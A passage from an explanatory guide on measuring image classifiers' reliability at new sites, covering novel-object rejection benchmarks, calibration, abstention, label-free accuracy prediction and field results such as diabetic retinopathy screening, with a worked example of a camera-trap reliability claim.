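Sometimes a whole category overlaps, as "hayfield" in Places does with ImageNet's "hay". In other cases, an image happens to contain a known object, such as a zebra in a picture labeled "striped".

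These faults penalise better classifiers. One picture of a flying fox, a kind of bat, has oranges in the background. A strong network recognised the oranges and accepted the picture, which the test counted as a mistake. A weaker network guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and rejected the picture, which the test counted as correct. Vaze's ImageNet tests are the two halves of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, so the correlations from them are less certain than they look. Krumpl's group also used the hard half, but they found the same rise and fall on simple artificial images, where hidden known objects are unlikely to be the cause.

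Another problem with ImageNet-O is that it is especially hard for ResNet-50 and similar networks. Its makers chose 2,000 pictures to which a ResNet-50 gave high confidence, much as they chose ImageNet-A's pictures because the network misclassified them. Scores on ImageNet-O also don't always measure rejection. *CLIMP* (Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) reports 49.8% top-1 accuracy for an image-text model, but top-1 accuracy requires a correct answer on the list, so this figure doesn't show how often the model would reject a novel object.

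Researchers have repaired the tests in several ways:

- **NINCO**, from Bitterwolf and colleagues, has 5,879 pictures in 64 novel categories. They inspected every picture themselves and dropped the ambiguous ones. They also recommend reporting each category separately, because an average hides failures such as doughnuts, 84% of which passed, often as bagels.
- **ImageNet-OOD**, from Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, has 31,807 pictures in 637 categories. They come from the full ImageNet collection, so they look like the known pictures in style. To avoid overlaps, the researchers removed every category that WordNet lists under "organism", which leaves an ecologist with no novel animals to test.
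- **OpenOOD** is shared software that runs many rejection methods under the same conditions. Krumpl's group used it with "near" sets of similar novel objects and "far" sets of dissimilar ones. Common settings don't clean the pictures, however, and those sets still included Textures and the hard half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark.

### A new object or a new style

A detector may reject an image because the object is new or because the image looks unusual. Yang and colleagues separated these two causes by comparing new objects in ordinary photographs with known objects in three kinds of image. The table shows how often the known object scored higher than the new one (the AUROC), averaged over 13 networks.

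| Score | Known objects in photographs | In art and cartoons | In sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 79.8% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Distance to nearest examples | 59.3% | 36.9% | 26.3% |

A detector that responded only to new objects would do well in all three columns. But the distance score ranked a sketch of a known object as less familiar than a photograph of a novel one about three times out of four. The highest probability was the least misleading of the three scores because it was close to chance on sketches and art.

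Small changes to a picture can have a similar effect. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a picture of an ostrich, the classifier still identified it correctly with 98% confidence. But the picture's energy score, which had been higher than those of 99% of the novel pictures, was now higher than those of only 84%.

This sensitivity may explain some of the newer methods' apparent progress, as they may have been detecting a change in the source of the pictures. The best newer method beat using the highest probability by 5.5 points of AUROC on OpenImage-O, whose pictures come from a different source than ImageNet's, but no method beat using the highest probability by as much as one point on ImageNet-OOD, where the source is the same.

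The opposite mistake happens when a novel object appears in familiar surroundings. Zohrabi and colleagues give the example of a cat on grass, which a classifier may mistake for a dog if it has learned to associate grass with dogs. Their method stores several average encodings for each category, so that animals on unusual backgrounds get their own. On datasets built around misleading cues, it lowered FPR95 by an average of 9.3 points compared with the next-best method. Camera traps are likely to have this problem because new species appear against the same backgrounds as known ones.

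### When none of the options fits

An image-text model such as CLIP can use the same kinds of score, with category names in place of learned weights. In Bitterwolf's tests, CLIP used this way was worse than classifiers trained on ImageNet at rejecting NINCO's novel objects, but it did well on the artificial images.

A tester can add "None of the above" to the options given to a multimodal language model. *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (Ranario, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models this way, including versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, on 9,161 pictures of crops, weeds, pests and diseases. Each question listed up to four categories plus "None of the above" and "I don't know", and the right category was missing from 30% of the questions.

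When the listed categories were plausible, most models picked a wrong one more often than they answered "None of the above". Implausible options, such as diseases of other crops, made the models reject the list more often, even when the right answer was on it. A high rejection rate is therefore meaningful only alongside the rate of false rejections.

The ranking of models also depends on the share of questions whose answer is not listed. Suppose model A gets 60% of questions right when the answer is listed and 20% when it is not, while model B gets 50% and 45%. If a tenth of the questions lack a listed answer, A leads by 56% to 49.5%. If half do, B leads by 47.5% to 40%. In Ranario's tests, changing the share from 30% to 10% or 50% moved a model's accuracy by up to 7.7 points and reordered the top models, although no answers had changed. Testers should report the two accuracies separately.

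*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas, 2026) used descriptions of birds and dogs as answer options instead of names. With the right description removed, models chose "None of the above" in only 3 to 33.5% of cases. Option length may partly explain this, because "None of the above" is shorter than any of the descriptions, and the same study found that models tend to choose longer options. On birds, GPT-4o scored 92.8% when the right description was longer than the others and 45.2% when it was shorter.

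Models do even worse when they aren't prompted to consider that every listed answer may be wrong. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) removed the right answers from questions about videos and found that nearly all models almost never pointed this out unless the question allowed for it. Even with a "none" option, they were about as confident in a wrong answer as they had been in the right one. Models may still detect the mismatch, since Kisel's group found that models given a closed list most often answered outside it when the picture showed nothing on the list.

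Each of Ranario's models runs on a single graphics card and used little reasoning before answering, so the largest commercial models may do better. A tester can check this by removing the right answer from some questions and comparing results for "None of the above" with results for a longer wording, such as "The animal in this picture does not belong to any of the species listed here".

### Testing rejection at a new site

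The most useful novel pictures come from the same cameras as the known ones and show animals that could plausibly turn up but aren't on the list. If such pictures are scarce, the ecologist can treat a known species as novel. For an image-text model, deleting "muntjac" from the list of names makes every muntjac picture novel. A supervised classifier has to be retrained without muntjac pictures, because deleting the category after training leaves an encoder that has already learned to recognise them. One network in Vaze and colleagues' tests had trained on some of the "novel" categories, and they suspected that this explained its unusually good results.

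The test should use the full list planned for the site, because a rejection rate measured with 50 species is a poor guide to the same method's rate with 1,000. The ecologist should set the threshold using separate pictures of known animals, including night-time and blurred ones, and count how many known animals the detector rejects in each condition. The ecologist should report the results for each novel species separately, starting with the look-alikes. With 100 independent pictures of one species, a measured pass rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a failure like the fur seal's.

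## Turning test results into a reliability claim

A classifier that scores 90% on its benchmark may be right in only about 72% of the answers it gives at a new site, even with a filter for unfamiliar objects. To estimate the second figure, a tester has to combine the effects of images that differ from the benchmark's, novel objects and the filter, and sometimes of a longer list of categories. Adding up the separate losses can give a badly wrong estimate, because the same change in images can do much more harm when the list is longer.

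### List length and shift together

Expected accuracy on k categories is the average of C^(k−1) over images, where C, the outscoring probability, is the chance that an image's correct category scores higher than one random rival. If C is 0.9999 for every image and fog lowers it to 0.9997, expected accuracy falls from 0.9999^(k−1) to 0.9997^(k−1).

| Categories | Clear pictures | Foggy pictures | Drop in points |
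|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 74% | 16 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 5% | 32 |

The fog triples the chance that any one wrong category outscores the correct one, from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. With only nine wrong categories, this barely changes accuracy, so a ten-category test would miss a shift that lowers accuracy by 16 points on 1,000 categories.

This result depends on the simplifying assumption that every image has the same C. Suppose instead that the fog completely hides the animal in a tenth of the pictures and leaves the rest clear. Accuracy then drops by about 10 points with 10 categories, 9 with 1,000 and 4 with 10,000. A short list of categories therefore understates the loss when a shift makes many pictures slightly less distinct, but not when it makes a few unrecognizable.

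Many shifted test sets cover few categories, such as LAION-C with 16, ObjectNet with 113 and ImageNet-R with 200. For ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, Taori and colleagues let models choose only among the categories shared with ImageNet. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) did the same for ImageNet-R and for the ordinary pictures it used as a baseline. Using the same 200 categories for both sets makes the comparison fair, but the result is the drop on those categories rather than on ImageNet's full 1,000.

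The 200 categories in ImageNet-A aren't a random sample. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) explains that the dataset's creators chose them so that any confusion among them would be an egregious error. The list therefore leaves out many of the similar categories that a classifier is most likely to confuse when an object is blurred or badly lit.

Few studies have scored models on shifted images with both a short and a long list of categories. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (Feuer, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) comes closest. It splits ImageNet's 1,000 categories into ten lists of 100 and compares the average results with those for the full list. It tests a CLIP model and SWSL, a ResNet-50 trained on a very large web collection as well as ImageNet.

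| Model | Categories | Standard images | Shifted images | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100 | 85.2% | 71.8% | 13.4 |
| CLIP | 1,000 | 59.9% | 43.1% | 16.8 |
| SWSL | 100 | 95.2% | 76.1% | 19.1 |
| SWSL | 1,000 | 83.6% | 68.6% | 15.0 |

The longer list made CLIP's drop larger and SWSL's smaller. The formula allows both patterns, but two models are too few to show which is more common. The comparison is also inexact, because some shifted sets include only some of ImageNet's categories.

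*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* tested CLIP on shifted images in two ways. The first used ImageNet's category names, pooling them where a dataset had broader categories. The second used each dataset's own names, which raised average effective robustness by 5 points and accuracy on ObjectNet by 2.3. Because this changed the wording as well as the number of names, the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the shorter list.

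Dünkel and colleagues compared generated pictures of 100 ImageNet categories with pictures of all 1,000. The smaller selection overstated ResNet-50's starting accuracy, but the drops under snow and cartoon styles were similar. This suggests their 100 categories were reasonably typical, but it doesn't show what happens when the list of possible answers grows.

Testers can measure how much the length of the category list affects their own model's accuracy on shifted pictures. An ImageNet classifier already computes scores for all 1,000 categories on every picture, so calculating accuracy on the same pictures with both the short list and the full one takes little extra computation. Some of the extra errors with the full list may be valid answers, because an added category can also describe the picture correctly.

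### What a confidence figure is worth

Many systems show a confidence figure beside each answer, usually the highest probability the classifier assigns to any category. Calibration measures how closely this figure matches how often the answers are right. For a well-calibrated classifier, about 80% of the answers with 80% confidence are right.

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence and compares each group's accuracy with its average confidence:

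ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers have an average confidence of 95% and are right 90% of the time. The other 400 have an average confidence of 70% and are right 75% of the time. Overall, confidence is 85% and accuracy is 84%, a gap of only 1 point. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 5 points, because overconfidence in one group doesn't cancel underconfidence in the other.

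Earlier studies found that neural networks were overconfident and became more so under distribution shift. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) confirmed this for three older designs but not for three newer ones, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, which were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older vision transformer (86.2% versus 81.8%) but had a higher expected calibration error (9.4 points versus 3.8).

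A shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, so it partly cancelled the newer models' underconfidence. On ImageNetV2, the newer models' ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while the older models' rose by 1.6 to 5.1. These results may not carry over to specialised images. On four medical image datasets, Hekler and colleagues found that network type mattered more than generation.

The standard fix is temperature scaling, which divides every category score by one number, T, before converting the scores into probabilities. Testers choose the T that makes confidence best match accuracy on a set of labelled images. A T above 1 lowers confidence. For the escaped wallaby with scores of 3, 0 and 0, setting T to 2 lowers the classifier's confidence from 91% to 69%. Scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so accuracy stays the same.

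Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 9.4 points to 1.6, but it can worsen calibration under a severe shift. At the two highest severities of ImageNet-C, EVA's ECE was 1.8 and 3.4 points higher with temperature scaling than without it. This is probably because scaling raised EVA's confidence to match its accuracy on clean pictures, which removed the underconfidence that would have offset the effect of the shift.

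In other cases, temperature scaling doesn't help. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 study of satellite-image models (not the 2025 paper with the same short title), fitted T on clear images and tested it on cloudy ones. The ECE was 40.0 points before scaling and 40.3 after. Combining several models helped somewhat but still left large errors.

A more promising approach, reported in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), is to include pictures of objects outside the label set when fitting T. Among classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models, this gave the best average calibration across familiar and shifted images on six of eight datasets. The method is practical for an ecologist because it doesn't require labelled pictures from the new site, although checking whether it worked there does.

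### Declining to answer

Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a classifier can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. If it gives every picture 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, its ECE is zero, but its confidence scores don't help find the errors. Abstention, declining to answer when a score falls below a threshold, works only if wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones.

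*ShiftGuard* (2026) gives the two standard measures:

coverage = answers given ÷ all images

selective risk = wrong answers given ÷ answers given

A stricter threshold lowers coverage and should also lower selective risk. If the threshold rejects every image, selective risk has no value, and *ShiftGuard* leaves it undefined rather than recording it as zero, which would make a system that never answers look perfect.

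Plotting accuracy against coverage for every threshold shows how useful abstention is. An ideal system would reject all its wrong answers before any right ones. If such a system got 800 of 1,000 pictures right, its accuracy would rise from 80% at full coverage to 88.9% when it answers 900 pictures and 100% when it answers 800. If it rejected pictures at random instead, its accuracy would stay at about 80%. Real systems fall between these two cases.

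*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that the real curve falls further below the ideal one as the shift grows. One of its tests used tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied none of the training images. Temperature scaling improved calibration but didn't close the gap between the curves, probably because it changes the confidence scores but hardly changes how they rank the images. Combining several separately trained models improved the ranking.

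A threshold that gives 95% accuracy on familiar pictures may give much lower accuracy at a new site and reject many more pictures than planned. Testers should fix the threshold first, then measure both coverage and accuracy on labelled pictures from the site. Results at the strictest thresholds need particular care because few answers remain. With 20 answers left, one error changes the measured accuracy by 5 points. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) compares scoring methods for CLIP and EVA and reports that its own method stayed stable in this range.

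### Predicting accuracy without labels

One of the simplest methods for predicting accuracy from unlabelled pictures uses a confidence threshold instead of agreement between classifiers. If a classifier is right on 90% of familiar test pictures, the tester finds the confidence level that it exceeds on 90% of those pictures. If it exceeds that level on only 75% of the pictures from the new site, the predicted accuracy there is 75%.

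*ODP-Bench* tested ten such methods on 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets, two of which are text. For each dataset, it measured the rank correlation between the methods' scores and the models' true accuracies. A correlation of 1 means the method ranked the models perfectly, 0 means no relation, and a negative value means it tended to rank worse models higher. The table shows the four methods that did best overall. One is the confidence threshold, and the others use agreement between models, the stability of a model's answers when the image changes slightly, and the mix of categories the model predicts.

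| Test images | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Stability | Category mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| ObjectNet | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| iWildCam (camera traps) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Terra Incognita (camera traps) | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.36 | −0.06 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.19 | −0.88 |
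| Chest X-rays, worst group | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 | −0.85 |

The benchmark counts a method as effective on a dataset if its correlation is above 0.7. None of the ten methods reached that level on either camera-trap dataset, so an ecologist has little reason to rely on them.

Misleading cues probably caused the failures in the last two rows. A model that relies on the background will confidently label a water bird on land as a land bird, so a method that treats high confidence as a sign of accuracy gives its best scores to some of the worst models.

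Even a perfect rank correlation wouldn't justify a claim about accuracy. If a method predicts 95%, 90% and 85% for three models whose true accuracies are 75%, 70% and 65%, the rank correlation is 1, but every prediction is 20 points too high. These methods can help choose between models or flag a site that needs checking. Accuracy itself can be estimated from labelled pictures, and 400 independent ones give a margin of error of about 4 points when accuracy is 80%.

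### One claim worked through

Suppose a classifier scores 90% on its benchmark and 80% on pictures of listed animals at a new site. A fifth of the animals photographed there are not on its list. A filter accepts 95% of the pictures of listed animals and 40% of the others. Out of 1,000 pictures:

| | Pictures | Accepted | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed animals | 800 | 760 | 608 |
| Novel animals | 200 | 80 | 0 |
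| All | 1,000 | 840 | 608 |

The system answers 84% of the pictures, and 608 of its 840 answers, or 72%, are right. Without the filter, 640 of 1,000 answers would be right, or 64%. The filter therefore helps, but accuracy is still 18 points below the benchmark score. In general,

share of answers that are right = p × a × (1 − v) ÷ [a × (1 − v) + b × v]

Here v is the share of pictures that show novel animals, a and b are the shares of listed and novel animals that the filter accepts, and p is the accuracy on the listed animals it accepts.

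The calculation assumes that the filter rejects right and wrong answers about listed animals equally often. A good filter rejects more of the wrong ones. If all 40 listed animals it rejected were ones the classifier had got wrong, 76% of the accepted answers would be right. If it had got all 40 right, the figure would be 71%. This assumption therefore matters less than some of the others:

| Change to the example | Pictures answered | Answers that are right |
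|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 72% |
| 5% of pictures show novel animals | 92% | 78% |
| 50% of pictures show novel animals | 68% | 56% |
| The filter accepts 77% of novel animals | 91% | 67% |
| Accuracy on listed animals is 70% | 84% | 63% |

The 77% is the average rate at which novel images passed Huang and Li's filter with 1,000 categories. All the rates must come from pictures like those at the site, with the full list of categories and the same threshold. Combining the accuracy from foggy pictures with a filter's results on clear ones would be a mistake, since fog may also cause the filter to reject more deer. The example also assumes that each picture shows one animal and that nobody is trying to deceive the classifier.

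Each rate has its own sampling error. Suppose the 80% comes from 400 pictures, the 40% from 100 and the share of novel animals from 500, all independent. The margin of error on the 72% is then about 4 points. Pictures from the same camera are not independent, so the real margin would be wider.

The calculation is most useful before deployment, for deciding whether a better filter or a more accurate classifier would help more. Once the system is running, it's simpler to have an expert check a random sample of its answers. This measures the final figure without relying on assumptions about how the rates combine.

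### Published results from use

In December 2021, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quoted Major General Daniel Simpson on an experimental US Air Force program for recognising targets. The program first used data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence, and he blamed the training data.

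That is a gap of about 65 points between confidence and accuracy, much larger than those Hekler and colleagues found on ImageNetV2. But the figures come from one official's spoken account, which did not include the number of test images. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so we can't tell which caused the failure.

The military's Maven system identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. An operator who knew only the 60% figure would trust the system too much in those conditions.

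Medical screening offers better-documented cases. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* (2022) tested software that looks for eye damage from diabetes. Its developers had used hospital photographs, which experts took with fixed cameras after widening the patients' pupils with drops. In the study, field workers in India went from house to house with handheld cameras and no drops. Among 11,199 patients, the software caught 62.7% of the eyes with disease serious enough to need a specialist. Only 29.6% of the eyes it flagged for such disease had it.

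Google's system for the same disease did much better in Indian clinics. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked 4,537 patients from 45 sites, randomly sampled from more than 600,000 the system had screened. On photographs clear enough to grade, the system caught 97.0% of severe cases (95% interval 92.6% to 99.2%) and correctly found no severe disease in 96.4% of the other patients. It graded the four severe cases it missed as moderate, so those patients still got a referral.

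These results were similar to those of earlier studies of the system. One likely reason is that its training images included three collections from Indian hospitals. Another is that it could leave a photograph ungraded, which it did for 20.9% of patients. Expert graders found only 13.1% of the photographs ungradable. Patients whose photographs the system left ungraded went to a specialist, so they still received care, but specialists had more patients to see.

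The study's figures may be slightly optimistic because it left out photographs on which the three graders couldn't agree. Several of its authors also worked for Google or its sister company Verily.

Even with these results, only 50.7% of the patients the system graded as severe had severe disease. Severe disease appeared in just 3.7% of gradable photographs, so a low rate of false alarms among the other patients produced about as many alarms as the true cases did. If a fifth of patients had severe disease, about 87% of the alarms would be correct at the same error rates. So a clinic can't assume the 50.7% applies to it without checking how common severe disease is among its own patients.

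### The form of a defensible claim

Brant and colleagues name the cameras, the sites, the dates and the range of uncertainty, so a reader can judge whether the results apply to another clinic. An ecologist's claim should be just as specific. Here is an invented example based on the worked calculation:

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Label set | Version 3 of the classifier chooses among 60 British species, and only the exact species counts as correct |
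| Image source | A random sample of animal pictures from 40 cameras in Northumberland, none of which supplied training images |
| Conditions | March to October 2026, day and night; 20% of pictures showed unlisted animals; 61% of night-time answers were right |
| Opponent | Nobody tried to deceive the classifier, and the test included no attacks |
| Rejection rule | Pictures with an energy score below 6.2 go to a volunteer, and the system answers the other 84% |
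| Result and interval | 72% of answers are right, with a 95% interval of 65% to 79% from resampling whole cameras |
| Expiry date | 31 October 2027, or earlier if the model, the list, the threshold or the cameras change |

The line about an opponent matters even when there is no opponent, because a reader might otherwise assume the 72% also applies to a poacher who wears a patterned jacket to fool the classifier. If deception is a real risk, the claim should describe the attacks the testers tried and separately report the accuracy under them.

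The expiry date depends on how quickly the site changes. The example includes no winter pictures, so the 72% shouldn't be applied to snow without another test. Regular checks can also show that a claim has expired early. For Google's system, graders reviewed about 400 random images each quarter across all its users. Samples of that size reveal only large changes. If accuracy is near 72% and each check covers 400 independent answers, the difference between two checks has a margin of error of about 6 points. An ecologist who needs to notice a 3-point drop would have to check about 1,700 answers each time.
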